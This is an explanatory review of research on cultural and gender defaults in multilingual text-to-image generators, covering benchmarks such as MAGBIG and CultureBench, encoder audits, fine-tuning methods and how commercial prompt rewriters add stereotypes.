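In recent systems, a weak surface effect may coexist with a Western default. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current generators, including FLUX.2 and Nano Banana 2, on prompts for 960 social situations. The prompts, such as "A family setting the rules for their home", did not specify how people treat one another. In both English and Chinese, that prompt produced pictures of parents and children working out the rules together.

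The situations cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, such as power distance, the acceptance of unequal authority. The study judged each picture only on the dimension that its situation was written to test. For a dimension with opposite orientations A and B, a generator's score is

S = (n_A − n_B) / (n_A + n_B + n_both)

where n_A and n_B count the pictures with evidence for only one orientation and n_both counts those with evidence for both. Switching from English to Chinese changed no dimension by more than 0.09 on average. Asking for a scene in China instead of the United States raised power distance by 0.31 with English prompts and 0.28 with Chinese ones, and made the pictures less individualist.

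Adding a US setting to an English prompt changed no dimension by more than 0.06, and pictures with no stated setting were generally closer to the US profile than to the Chinese one. So the default was roughly American in these respects, and the prompt's language did little to change it.

Prompts that named China could also mix culture with stereotype. In one example, Nano Banana 2 showed a guest bowing slightly and offering something with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit, the high-collared jacket associated with Sun Yat-sen and Mao. The respect for an elder matches survey data on China, but the suit is a stereotypical symbol of the country.

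These scores depend on AI judges' interpretations of posture and conversation. The judges agreed with human reviewers on 82.9% of decisions, but that check used only 20 pictures. Prompt rewriting could also explain the small effect of language. Several of the systems rewrite prompts before drawing, and Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 always rewrite them in English. A generator that receives only English can't respond to foreign letters, whatever encoder it uses.

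Language still affects other things that generators draw. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduces LingT2I, a benchmark of 33,000 prompts in ten languages that covers both the content of pictures and the text inside them. Tests with it showed unequal performance between languages and recurring patterns linked to each language's cultural context. This needn't conflict with the result on values, because a Chinese prompt could change the buildings and clothes in a picture without changing how the family discusses its rules.

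### When should the picture follow the language?

Researchers disagree about what a multilingual generator should do. Shi and colleagues argue that language carries cultural connotations and that pictures should preserve them, so their benchmark rewards pictures that fit the culture associated with the prompt's language. Holtermann and colleagues start from the intuition that prompts with the same meaning should produce similar pictures, whatever their language. The same behaviour could therefore raise a generator's score on one test and lower it on the other.

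Struppek and colleagues are unsure that the surface effect is a bug. They question whether everyone should get Western pictures by default, and point out that people can use a letter from their own script to get faces, buildings and food more like those of their own culture. But this works poorly, because someone writing in an African language that uses ọ would get Vietnamese-looking pictures from DALL-E 2, and even a letter with the right association can reproduce stereotypes from the training captions. A supplier of ready-made prompts could also use these letters to add racial stereotypes to a customer's pictures unnoticed.

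Holtermann and colleagues conclude that the desirable score depends on the prompt. For "house of the president", they think it may be appropriate for the language to suggest the country, but a medieval knight should look the same in any language. They recommend that generators adjust to the type of prompt, which is a better target than a high score for every prompt.

But their own score can't yet guide that adjustment, because it requires an average picture for the identity named in the prompt, and there is none for the president's house or the knight.

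## Do English associations about gender and race travel with the encoder?

English anchoring is easier to measure by counting portraits of men and women than by judging whether a wedding looks Western, which people can disagree about. If English CLIP places "engineer" closer to photographs of men than of women, a student encoder that copies its vectors will do the same with the Chinese word 工程师, although Chinese nouns have no grammatical gender. Finding English associations in such a language would support the view that distillation copies what English captions taught CLIP, and cultural defaults would presumably carry over in the same way.

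Many societies share these associations. Photographs from China may also show mostly male engineers, so a male skew in images from Chinese prompts is weak evidence of an English source. The evidence would be stronger if the skew matched the one from English prompts occupation by occupation, especially for occupations whose gender balance differs between countries. Most doctors in Russia are women, for example, so if a Russian prompt for a doctor produced mostly men, Russian photographs would be an unlikely cause.

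### MAGBIG: portraits of 150 occupations

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of gender bias in multilingual generators. Its benchmark, MAGBIG, covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives (as in "a photo of an ambitious person") in nine languages. Arabic, German, Spanish, French and Italian mark gender on nouns for people. English and Japanese mark it only on pronouns, and the paper classes Chinese and Korean as having no grammatical gender.

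Each occupation has a direct prompt, such as "a photo of an accountant", and an indirect one that describes the work without the noun, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". In the five languages with gendered nouns, the direct prompt uses the masculine form, which by convention can refer to anyone. The team added explicitly feminine prompts in those languages, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. The benchmark has 3,630 prompts.

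Five generators produced 100 portraits per prompt, more than 1.8 million in total. They were AltDiffusion, MuLan, MultiFusion (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and the newer CogView4 and Lumina 2. AltDiffusion was probably the nine-language version, m9, because the paper lists German as a language the model doesn't officially support. The FairFace classifier then labelled each face as male or female.

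The score is the mean absolute deviation from an even split:

MAD = (1/|X|) Σₓ |P(x) − 0.5|

where X is the set of prompts and P(x) is the share of pictures for prompt x that look, say, female. Suppose that 10 of 100 accountants, 95 of 100 nurses and 60 of 100 teachers look female (invented numbers). The deviations are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10, so the score is 0.32. The maximum is 0.5, when every prompt produces only one gender. A generator that tossed a coin for each picture would score about 0.04, because 100 tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads.

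Friedrich and colleagues found substantial bias in all five generators and all nine languages. Bias was generally lower for adjectives than for occupations, and AltDiffusion's occupation bias was weaker than the other models'. The amount of bias varied between languages, but the variation did not match differences in their grammar. MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns for occupations.

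The score fell close to chance in some languages that a generator had not been trained on. This was a sign of failure, because the pictures also matched their prompts poorly, and some prompts needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 recognisable faces. A low score therefore means little unless the pictures also match the prompt.

### Which results fit copying?

The bias in Chinese and Korean best fits the idea that associations are copied from English, because the nouns in those prompts don't indicate gender. But this evidence appears to come from AltDiffusion alone. The team tested MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2 only in languages that both AltDiffusion and MultiFusion support, and MultiFusion supports neither Chinese nor Korean.

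The published examples for "accountant" also look alike across languages. MultiFusion and AltDiffusion drew mostly White men in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish. An English embedding shared by the other four languages would produce this result, but masculine nouns could also explain why the accountants are men, and pictures from Europe could explain why they are White. Since MAGBIG measures only gender, these examples are its only evidence about race. Examples from Chinese or Japanese prompts would have been more informative, although the prompt's language alone can change how people in the pictures look.

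English associations don't carry over perfectly, because translations don't all produce the same demographic split as the English prompt. In one pair of MultiFusion pictures made from the same starting noise, the English word "doctor" and the German "Doktor" produced nearly identical portraits, but the perceived gender differed, evidently because of the German noun.

Distillation from English could produce a similar shift through its translations. Suppose that, of 100 English captions about doctors, 60 give no gender, 20 include "his" and 20 include "her" (these numbers are also invented). A translator that takes the pronouns into account will use the feminine Ärztin for the 20 captions with "her" and the masculine Arzt for the other 80. Of those 80, a quarter are about men and none are explicitly about women. A student's vector for Arzt is the average of its English counterparts, so it would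 lean further towards men than the English "doctor" does.

Translation programs can also add their own stereotypes. When Friedrich and colleagues needed masculine nouns for their direct prompts, they sometimes had to generate 100 alternative translations to find one, particularly for occupations such as "maid" that programs tend to translate as feminine. M-CLIP and AltCLIP learned largely from machine translations, and nobody would have corrected millions of captions this way. Some gender associations in a distilled encoder may therefore come from the translation program instead of English CLIP.

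The indirect prompts help separate the noun's effect from other causes of bias. They lowered the bias on average, with large reductions in French and for AltDiffusion, but didn't remove it. The word for "person" is grammatically feminine in German, French, Spanish and Italian, so masculine grammar can't explain the remaining bias. Associations with the work itself are a more likely cause, though these could come from the encoder or the image network.

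German also has a gender-inclusive written form that joins the masculine and feminine nouns with a star, as in "Jurist*in" (lawyer). Using it in prompts reduced the bias slightly, mainly by turning male faces into female ones. This is probably because the tokenizer splits the word into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. Without the star, these are the same pieces as in the ordinary feminine "Juristin", so the generator draws a woman. A change caused by a German suffix is unlikely to come from English CLIP's vector for "lawyer".

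AltDiffusion's weaker occupation bias could mean that multilingual training diluted an English association, or that its encoder copied the teacher's occupation words imprecisely, which would make gender more random. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the generators also differ in their image networks and training pictures. MuLan's developers kept the English-trained image network frozen, so an English stereotype in its Italian pictures may come from that network rather than the encoder.

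MAD also discards the direction of the bias. If English prompts gave 90% female nurses and 10% female engineers, and Chinese prompts gave the reverse, both languages would score 0.40. Similar scores therefore don't show that two languages share stereotypes. A better measure of copying would be the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in the English pictures and in the Chinese pictures.

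When the prompt used an explicitly feminine noun, the generators drew women almost every time. They could draw a female firefighter but seldom did unless the prompt specified a woman. Similarly, AltDiffusion drew Chinese-looking scenes more reliably when the caption said "Chinese-style".

### An audit of the encoders themselves

Testing an encoder without a generator avoids the problem of separating it from the image network. Al Sahili and colleagues did this by comparing face photographs with captions in ten languages. The May 2025 preprint of their audit covers three multilingual models:

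- M-CLIP, distilled from English CLIP.
- NLLB-CLIP, which replaces CLIP's text encoder with the encoder of the translation model NLLB.
- CAPIVARA-CLIP, which adds small trainable layers to an existing CLIP model to improve it in languages with few captions.

The photographs came from FairFace, the dataset used to train the classifier of the same name, and PATA, a dataset made for testing stereotypes. The captions covered crime ("thief"), communion (warmth and honesty, as in "a trustworthy person"), and agency (power and status, as in "a powerful person"). For each group, such as women, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between the group's photographs and a caption. They then compared these averages between groups to get a score called skew.

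M-CLIP should be especially informative because it shares CLIP's image encoder. Any difference between their scores must therefore come from the text vectors. If M-CLIP's text encoder copied CLIP's perfectly, it would have the same skew in English and in every exact translation.

The version published in December 2025 adds SigLIP 2, a debiased model. According to its abstract, every multilingual model had a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline. Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that the shared encoders of NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2 carry English gender stereotypes into gender-neutral languages, while "loosely coupled encoders" largely avoid this. These two conclusions are in tension, because the student model added the extra skew rather than copying it from the English baseline.

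### The tables don't support the conclusions

The preprint's tables contradict much of its text. The text gives NLLB-CLIP a gender-crime skew of 2.58 in English, eleven times the 0.23 of the larger English CLIP. In the table of results by language, however, 2.58 is the model's race-crime skew, and its gender-crime skew is only 0.07. The summary table lists 2.58 under a third heading, gender-agency.

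The summary table's column headings are probably wrong, because its values for all three multilingual models match the detailed table if the columns are read in a different order. Among the English baselines, each of OpenAI's two CLIP models has exactly the same three gender scores on FairFace as on PATA, which is very unlikely for two different sets of photographs.

The following gender-crime skews on FairFace come from the detailed table, averaged over the language groups that the preprint uses.

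| Model | English | Turkish, Persian and Finnish | Spanish, French and Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CLIP | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| NLLB-CLIP | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

For English, M-CLIP scores 0.87, higher than its teacher's 0.23, but NLLB-CLIP scores 0.07, lower than both English models of its size (0.45 and 1.19). The claim that every multilingual model has a stronger gender skew is therefore false on this measure.

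The evidence that English stereotypes carry over to gender-neutral languages is weaker still. The preprint's text reports average gender-crime skews across Turkish, Persian and Finnish of 0.06 for M-CLIP and 3.11 for NLLB-CLIP. The detailed table reverses the order on FairFace, with 0.51 for M-CLIP and 0.32 for NLLB-CLIP, though most of M-CLIP's average comes from Turkish. On PATA, the averages are 0.13 and 0.28, respectively. NLLB-CLIP's English skew is also only 0.07 on FairFace and 0.12 on PATA, so its encoder has little English association to carry over.

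Gendered languages do not consistently increase the skew either, contrary to the abstract. M-CLIP's skew scores are lower in Spanish, French and Slovenian than in the three gender-neutral languages. The contrast between shared and loosely coupled encoders is also doubtful, because M-CLIP too uses a single network for all its languages.

One increase, in race-communion skew, remains despite the confusion over columns. In English, the three multilingual models' skews range from 1.38 to 4.49 across the two sets of photographs. The English models' skews are at most 0.59, whether their rows follow the printed headings or the same altered order as the other models' rows. This suggests a real difference between the encoders, but the formula for skew makes its size hard to interpret.

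### Why the ratio is unstable

For two groups A and B with average similarities p_A and p_B to a caption, the skew is the larger of two ratios:

max( |p_A − p_B| / |p_B| , |p_B − p_A| / |p_A| )

The skew's denominator is a cosine similarity, which can be close to zero or negative. The same gap of 0.01 between the groups can therefore produce very different skews. With invented similarities of 0.250 and 0.240, the skew is 0.04. With 0.020 and 0.010 it is 1, and with 0.0105 and 0.0005 it is 20.

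A new text encoder can lower all the similarities without changing the gaps between groups, which would raise the skew even though the association was no stronger. Translating the caption could have the same effect. NLLB-CLIP's race-crime skew on FairFace is 2.58 in English and 17.27 in Finnish. That jump seems more likely to come from a denominator near zero than from a sevenfold stronger stereotype in Finnish.

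Poor understanding of a language lowers MAGBIG's score by making gender in generated portraits nearly random, but it could raise the audit's score by bringing similarities close to zero. This may partly explain the audit's high scores in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa.

Even a stable measure would need a more careful baseline, because a multilingual model can look better or worse than "English CLIP" depending on which English model one chooses. The two OpenAI models have gender-crime skews of 0.23 and 1.19, a larger difference than the one between CLIP and M-CLIP. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili et al., 2025), an audit of English models, identifies the source of the training data as the key determinant of bias and disputes the assumption that larger models are automatically fairer.

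The choice of test photographs also affects measured bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) hid 10% of the objects in test images, which shifted the measured gender bias of the smaller CLIP model by 16.6% on average. FairFace's cropped faces leave less room for objects, but hair, clothing and lighting could still affect a score.

The audit's photographs would allow a more direct test of copying. For each caption c, one could compute

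b(c) = average similarity to photographs of men − average similarity to photographs of women

using CLIP for the English caption and M-CLIP for its Turkish translation. This keeps the direction of the association and divides by nothing. If the student had copied the teacher, the two values would nearly agree for every caption, and if it had exaggerated the teacher's associations, the Turkish values would have the same signs but larger sizes.

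## What has been shown to change the default?

Users and developers can alter what a generator draws by changing the prompt, the text encoder or the image network's training. Many commercial services also rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, and so far researchers have mostly found that this adds defaults instead of removing them.

### Naming the culture

Adding a phrase such as "Chinese-style" to the prompt is the simplest remedy and one of the most effective. It raised AltDiffusion's score on CultureBench from 23.05 to 44.39. But users have to know about the default and state what an illustrator from their own country would assume.

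Naming a country does less to change how people in a picture behave. Lyu and colleagues compare their results with national scores based on surveys. China scores 80 out of 100 on acceptance of unequal authority and the United States 40; on indulgence, or relatively free enjoyment, China scores 24 and the United States 68. All six generators leaned towards equality and enjoyment, and a Chinese setting usually changed the strength of a leaning but not its direction. When the setting in English prompts changed from the United States to China, 32 of 36 scores (six generators on six dimensions) kept their direction. Indian and Thai settings had similar effects on the three commercial systems in the study.

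The national scores summarise survey answers, so they aren't a target for pictures. But they do suggest that naming China in a prompt can produce Chinese clothes and buildings around a family that behaves much as it would have otherwise.

### Working inside the text encoder

Shi and colleagues tried to make a bare noun produce what the longer phrase produces. They tested two changes to the text encoders of AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion without changing the image networks. For both changes, they first looked for the encoder layer that responds most to cultural wording.

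In each layer, attention weights determine how much one token's vector draws on another's. The team used CultureBench's paired captions, with and without a modifier such as "Japanese-style". For every layer l, they measured the attention between the modifier and the noun, written CA, and averaged the difference over N pairs:

ΔCA(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ [CA(caption i with modifier, l) − CA(caption i without modifier, l)]

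The paper doesn't explain how to compute the last term when a caption without a modifier has no modifier tokens to measure. The reported difference peaked at layer 14 in AltDiffusion's encoder and layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion's.

The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention values in that layer. This is a small network that converts a set of internal values into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one time, and learns to rebuild the original values from the list. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable. To find the features linked to a culture, they gave each of the 4,096 features a score:

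score = share of cases in which the feature is active × its average strength when active

A feature's score is the share of Japanese-style captions in which it is active, multiplied by its average strength. With invented numbers, a feature active in 80% of these captions with an average strength of 2 would score 1.6, while one active in 5% with a strength of 10 would score 0.5. The researchers kept the few features with by far the highest scores and dropped any that also responded strongly to the plain captions. Removing these culture-sensitive units sharply lowered both models' scores.

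To strengthen a culture in the picture, the method multiplies its features by 1 + λ and converts the feature list back into attention values. λ is set to 6, so each selected feature becomes seven times as strong. The generator doesn't need to be trained. Multiplication can't strengthen a feature whose value is zero, so the method can work only if the bare noun already activates the features a little. Its success therefore supports the view that these models contain unused cultural knowledge. However, some of the captions without modifiers include details such as upturned eaves, which could activate the features independently of the noun.

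The other change adds a small trainable module to the same layer:

h̃ = h + g(W₂ σ(W₁ h))

Here h is the layer's usual output, W₁ and W₂ are the trained matrices, σ is a nonlinear function and g keeps the size of the addition stable. In training, the generator produced an image from a caption without a modifier, and the loss was the pixel-by-pixel squared difference between that image and the photograph CultureBench pairs with the caption. Training ran for 2,000 steps with one photograph per step, so it used at most 2,000 of the roughly 5,550 training photographs.

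The table gives the percentage of pictures that the automatic judges matched to the culture of the prompt's language.

| Condition | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bare noun, model unchanged | 23.05 | 21.65 |
| Bare noun, random features amplified | 20.38 | 21.04 |
| Bare noun, cultural features amplified | 30.06 | 33.91 |
| Bare noun, random version of the training | 21.04 | 22.34 |
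| Bare noun, module trained in the cultural layer | 32.66 | 36.63 |
| Culture named in the caption, model unchanged | 44.39 | 35.62 |

The random controls had almost no effect, so the gains depend on which features or layer the team changed. In PEA-Diffusion, both changes make a prompt with only the noun work about as well as one that names the culture. In AltDiffusion, they close only a third to just under half of the gap between the two prompts, so a user would still get better results by naming the culture.

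The module's score may partly reflect similarities between its training data and the benchmark. The team kept the test photographs out of training, but the same people had collected both sets in the same way. The 100 captions from outside CultureBench are a better check. On these, the module raised AltDiffusion from 15 to 32 and PEA-Diffusion from 15 to 35, which are gains too large to attribute to chance. Amplification raised them only to 20 and 22, and gains that small could be due to chance in a sample of 100 captions.

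The module's result is the best evidence so far that changing only a multilingual encoder can shift the default. It also weakens the case that AltDiffusion's U-Net causes its weak response to language, because the same U-Net produced more recognisable pictures when given different embeddings.

### Choosing the culture, and the risk of stereotypes

Someone has to choose which features to amplify, and that choice determines which culture appears. Shi and colleagues' benchmark ties each language to one region. A service that copied this rule would give a Mexican user who writes in Spanish buildings from Spain.

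The rule could also make images worse when a prompt names a culture other than the one its language suggests. If someone asks in Chinese for a German wedding, amplifying the Chinese features would presumably make the wedding look less German. AltDiffusion is unusually good at following the named culture in such prompts, and the paper doesn't test whether it still does so after either change.

More recognisable pictures can also be more stereotyped. Shi and colleagues say that pictures move towards the "prototypical features of the target culture" as λ rises. The score also rose, reaching 35.92 at λ = 7, but fell to 32.61 at λ = 8.

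As a safeguard, the dataset's rules require cultural cues to suit the context and be roughly consistent with real-world statistics about the culture. Experts reviewed the photographs, giving priority to removing stereotyped ones, and checked the modifiers that a language model had written for the captions. This approach is sensible and should make the trained module safer than one trained on unfiltered search results.

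But the safeguard covers only the material used to build the benchmark, and the risk is in the generated pictures. The judges choose a country for each picture, and the score doesn't penalise clichés. In the user study, 50 experts in cultural studies rated the pictures, but the published questions show that they were asked which country a picture comes from or how well it fits, say, "the Japanese style", and not whether it is a stereotype.

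Stereotypes even raise a recognition score, because a cue identifies a country when it is much more common there than elsewhere. Suppose that 1% of everyday photographs from Japan show a kimono, compared with 0.01% of those from other countries (invented numbers). A kimono is then 100 times as common in the Japanese photographs, although 99% of them don't have one. A generator that put a kimono in every picture would get an excellent score and badly misrepresent Japan. To apply their own rule about real-world statistics, Shi and colleagues would have to generate many pictures from one prompt and count how often each cue appears.

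### Training the image network on other pictures

Developers can also retrain the image network on pictures from the culture concerned. In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues did this for China with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They translated into English all the captions in the Chinese part of a LAION collection, which has 143 million image-caption pairs. They then selected 300,000 pairs and fine-tuned the model on them for a single pass.

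They worried mainly about bad translations, so they chose pairs by adding up three similarity scores. These compared the translated caption with the Chinese original, with the image, and with a list of objects a detection program found in the image. The object score was meant to ensure that the caption mentions what is in the image.

Human annotators rated pictures generated from 500 English prompts that GPT-4 wrote about Chinese scenes, such as a tea ceremony or a dragon dance. The average rating for cultural appropriateness rose from 3.61 before fine-tuning to 4.71 afterwards. A version trained on 300,000 randomly chosen image-text pairs reached 4.22, so more than half of the gain came from using Chinese web images, even with unfiltered translations. Ratings for visual appeal also rose, from 3.06 to 3.92, so some of the improvement was probably in general picture quality.

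This resembles the control missing from the AltDiffusion study, which would have used images from another culture with English captions. It suggests that new images can greatly improve how a generator depicts a culture, even without a multilingual encoder. But no matching version was trained on the original Chinese captions, so the experiment can't show what a multilingual encoder would have added.

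A few hundred carefully chosen images may be enough to change the default. For *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) recruited at least five people for each of China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, all of whom had lived in that country for at least five years. The recruits supplied 150 to 200 images per country, covering both traditional and modern life, and wrote the captions.

With so few images, ordinary fine-tuning tends to make a model reproduce its training pictures. The team reduced this by also using plainer, automatically written captions for the same images and penalising the model when the detailed caption led to a very different result. They then used Stable Diffusion's own mistakes as counterexamples. For each community photograph, the original model drew a picture with the same layout, and training minimised

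max( d(x̂, x⁺) − w·d(x̂, x⁻) + m, 0 )

where x̂ is the new model's picture, x⁺ the photograph, x⁻ the original model's version, d a distance between image features, w a weight and m a margin. The model is penalised until its picture is clearly closer to the photograph than to the old version. Because the layouts match, what remains different should mostly be cultural detail.

In a survey, 51 people with experience of the five countries ranked four pictures for each prompt, from 1 (best) to 4. Unlike the CultureBench study, this one asked about stereotypes directly. On that question, Stable Diffusion's average rank was 2.98 and the full method's was 1.91. On how well the pictures represented the culture, the average ranks were 3.07 and 1.84. These results suggest that a generator can become more representative and less stereotyped at once. However, the survey's four questions produced almost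 identical rankings, so some people may just have put their favorite picture first each time.

The SCoFT team trained on top of Stable Diffusion. Neither the SCoFT study nor the Chinese study tried a multilingual encoder or measured a default. The prompts in the Chinese study describe Chinese scenes, and the SCoFT team says its method concentrates on prompts that specify a culture. The SCoFT paper shows more varied people for "a photo of a person", but only as an example.

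Fine-tuning methods would probably affect the default in different ways. A model fine-tuned on translated Chinese captions may produce more Chinese weddings for everyone who enters the English word "wedding". SCoFT produces a fine-tuned model for each country, so a service would have to choose which one to run. This is the same problem as choosing which features to amplify.

### Prompts that the service rewrites

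All of these remedies depend on the user's words reaching the encoder, but many commercial services have a language model rewrite the prompt first. Urman and colleagues collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 for 8,960 test prompts. These cover the team's 280 everyday subjects in plain English and in 31 combinations of language and place.

They measured how far naming a place moved the rewritten text:

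markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt without a place and e_c that of the version with one. The averages for the United States, the lowest in each service, were between 0.21 and 0.31, while Finland, in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. A high value isn't bad in itself, since a Finnish scene ought to differ from an unspecified one.

Their flattening score is more informative about stereotypes. It averages the share of the vocabulary added for a place that is distinctive to that place and the share of the 280 prompts that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest. Their top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96% of prompts. For the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree.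 A judge could easily name the country from that picture, which is another reason to distrust recognition as a measure of cultural quality.

The team tested whether the added words cause stereotyped pictures by giving both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.2. The prompts were about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. With the rewritten prompts, the flattening score, computed from automatic descriptions of the pictures, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the generators drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too.

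A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting a prompt from the effect of its language. Rewriting an English prompt that named Switzerland changed the pictures substantially and added lederhosen and fondue. The pictures from the rewritten prompt differed only slightly more from those made with plain German, French or Italian prompts than from those made with the original English prompt.

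The rewriter is therefore a cause of stereotypes, though not the only one. In the three commercial services, on average only 33 to 46% of the words that best distinguished a place's pictures were also among those that best distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest may have come from the image model. The causal test used rewrites from only one small language model, which the researchers themselves had chosen for GPT-Image.

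The prompts in these experiments named a place, so the results don't show how much rewriting contributes to the default when the user names none. The examples suggest it can contribute a lot. Imagen 4's rewriter turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, she in a white sundress and he in a linen shirt. DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into five people picnicking in a park, with an East Asian mother, a white father, and children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. A generator would be unlikely to learn that default from ordinary family photographs, and somebody at OpenAI probably intended the diversity.

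Lyu and colleagues compared two open generators with their prompt rewriters on and off. Turning on HiDream's rewriter changed the score for needing certainty from −0.357 to 0.182, reversing its sign, while turning on FLUX.2's lowered it from 0.411 to 0.142. Under the same scoring, switching from English to Chinese without naming a country changed none of the six systems' scores by more than about 0.2. One prompt described someone who had chosen between a family celebration and a personal plan. HiDream's rewriter left out the family and described a joyful person on a mountain summit, so the picture went from expressing only collectivism to expressing individualism.

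Changing the encoder can't undo this. If p is the user's prompt, R the rewriter, E the encoder and G the image network, the picture is

G(E(R(p)))

and the encoder receives only R(p). Suppose the rewriter turns both शादी and "wedding" into the same English paragraph about a bride in a white gown. The two prompts then give the encoder identical input, and no encoder can recover which language the user wrote in. A better encoder would make matters slightly worse, because it would follow the white gown more faithfully. If the rewriter returned शादी unchanged, the choice of encoder would matter again.

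For the same reason, it is convenient to change a default at the rewriter. A service that knew where its user lived could have the rewriter describe a wedding from that place, or vary the kind of wedding from one picture to the next, without retraining the image model. Urman and colleagues leave open whether changes at this stage would be enough. Outsiders can study the question only while companies disclose the rewritten text. xAI's image service stopped returning it around March 2026, before the team could test the service.
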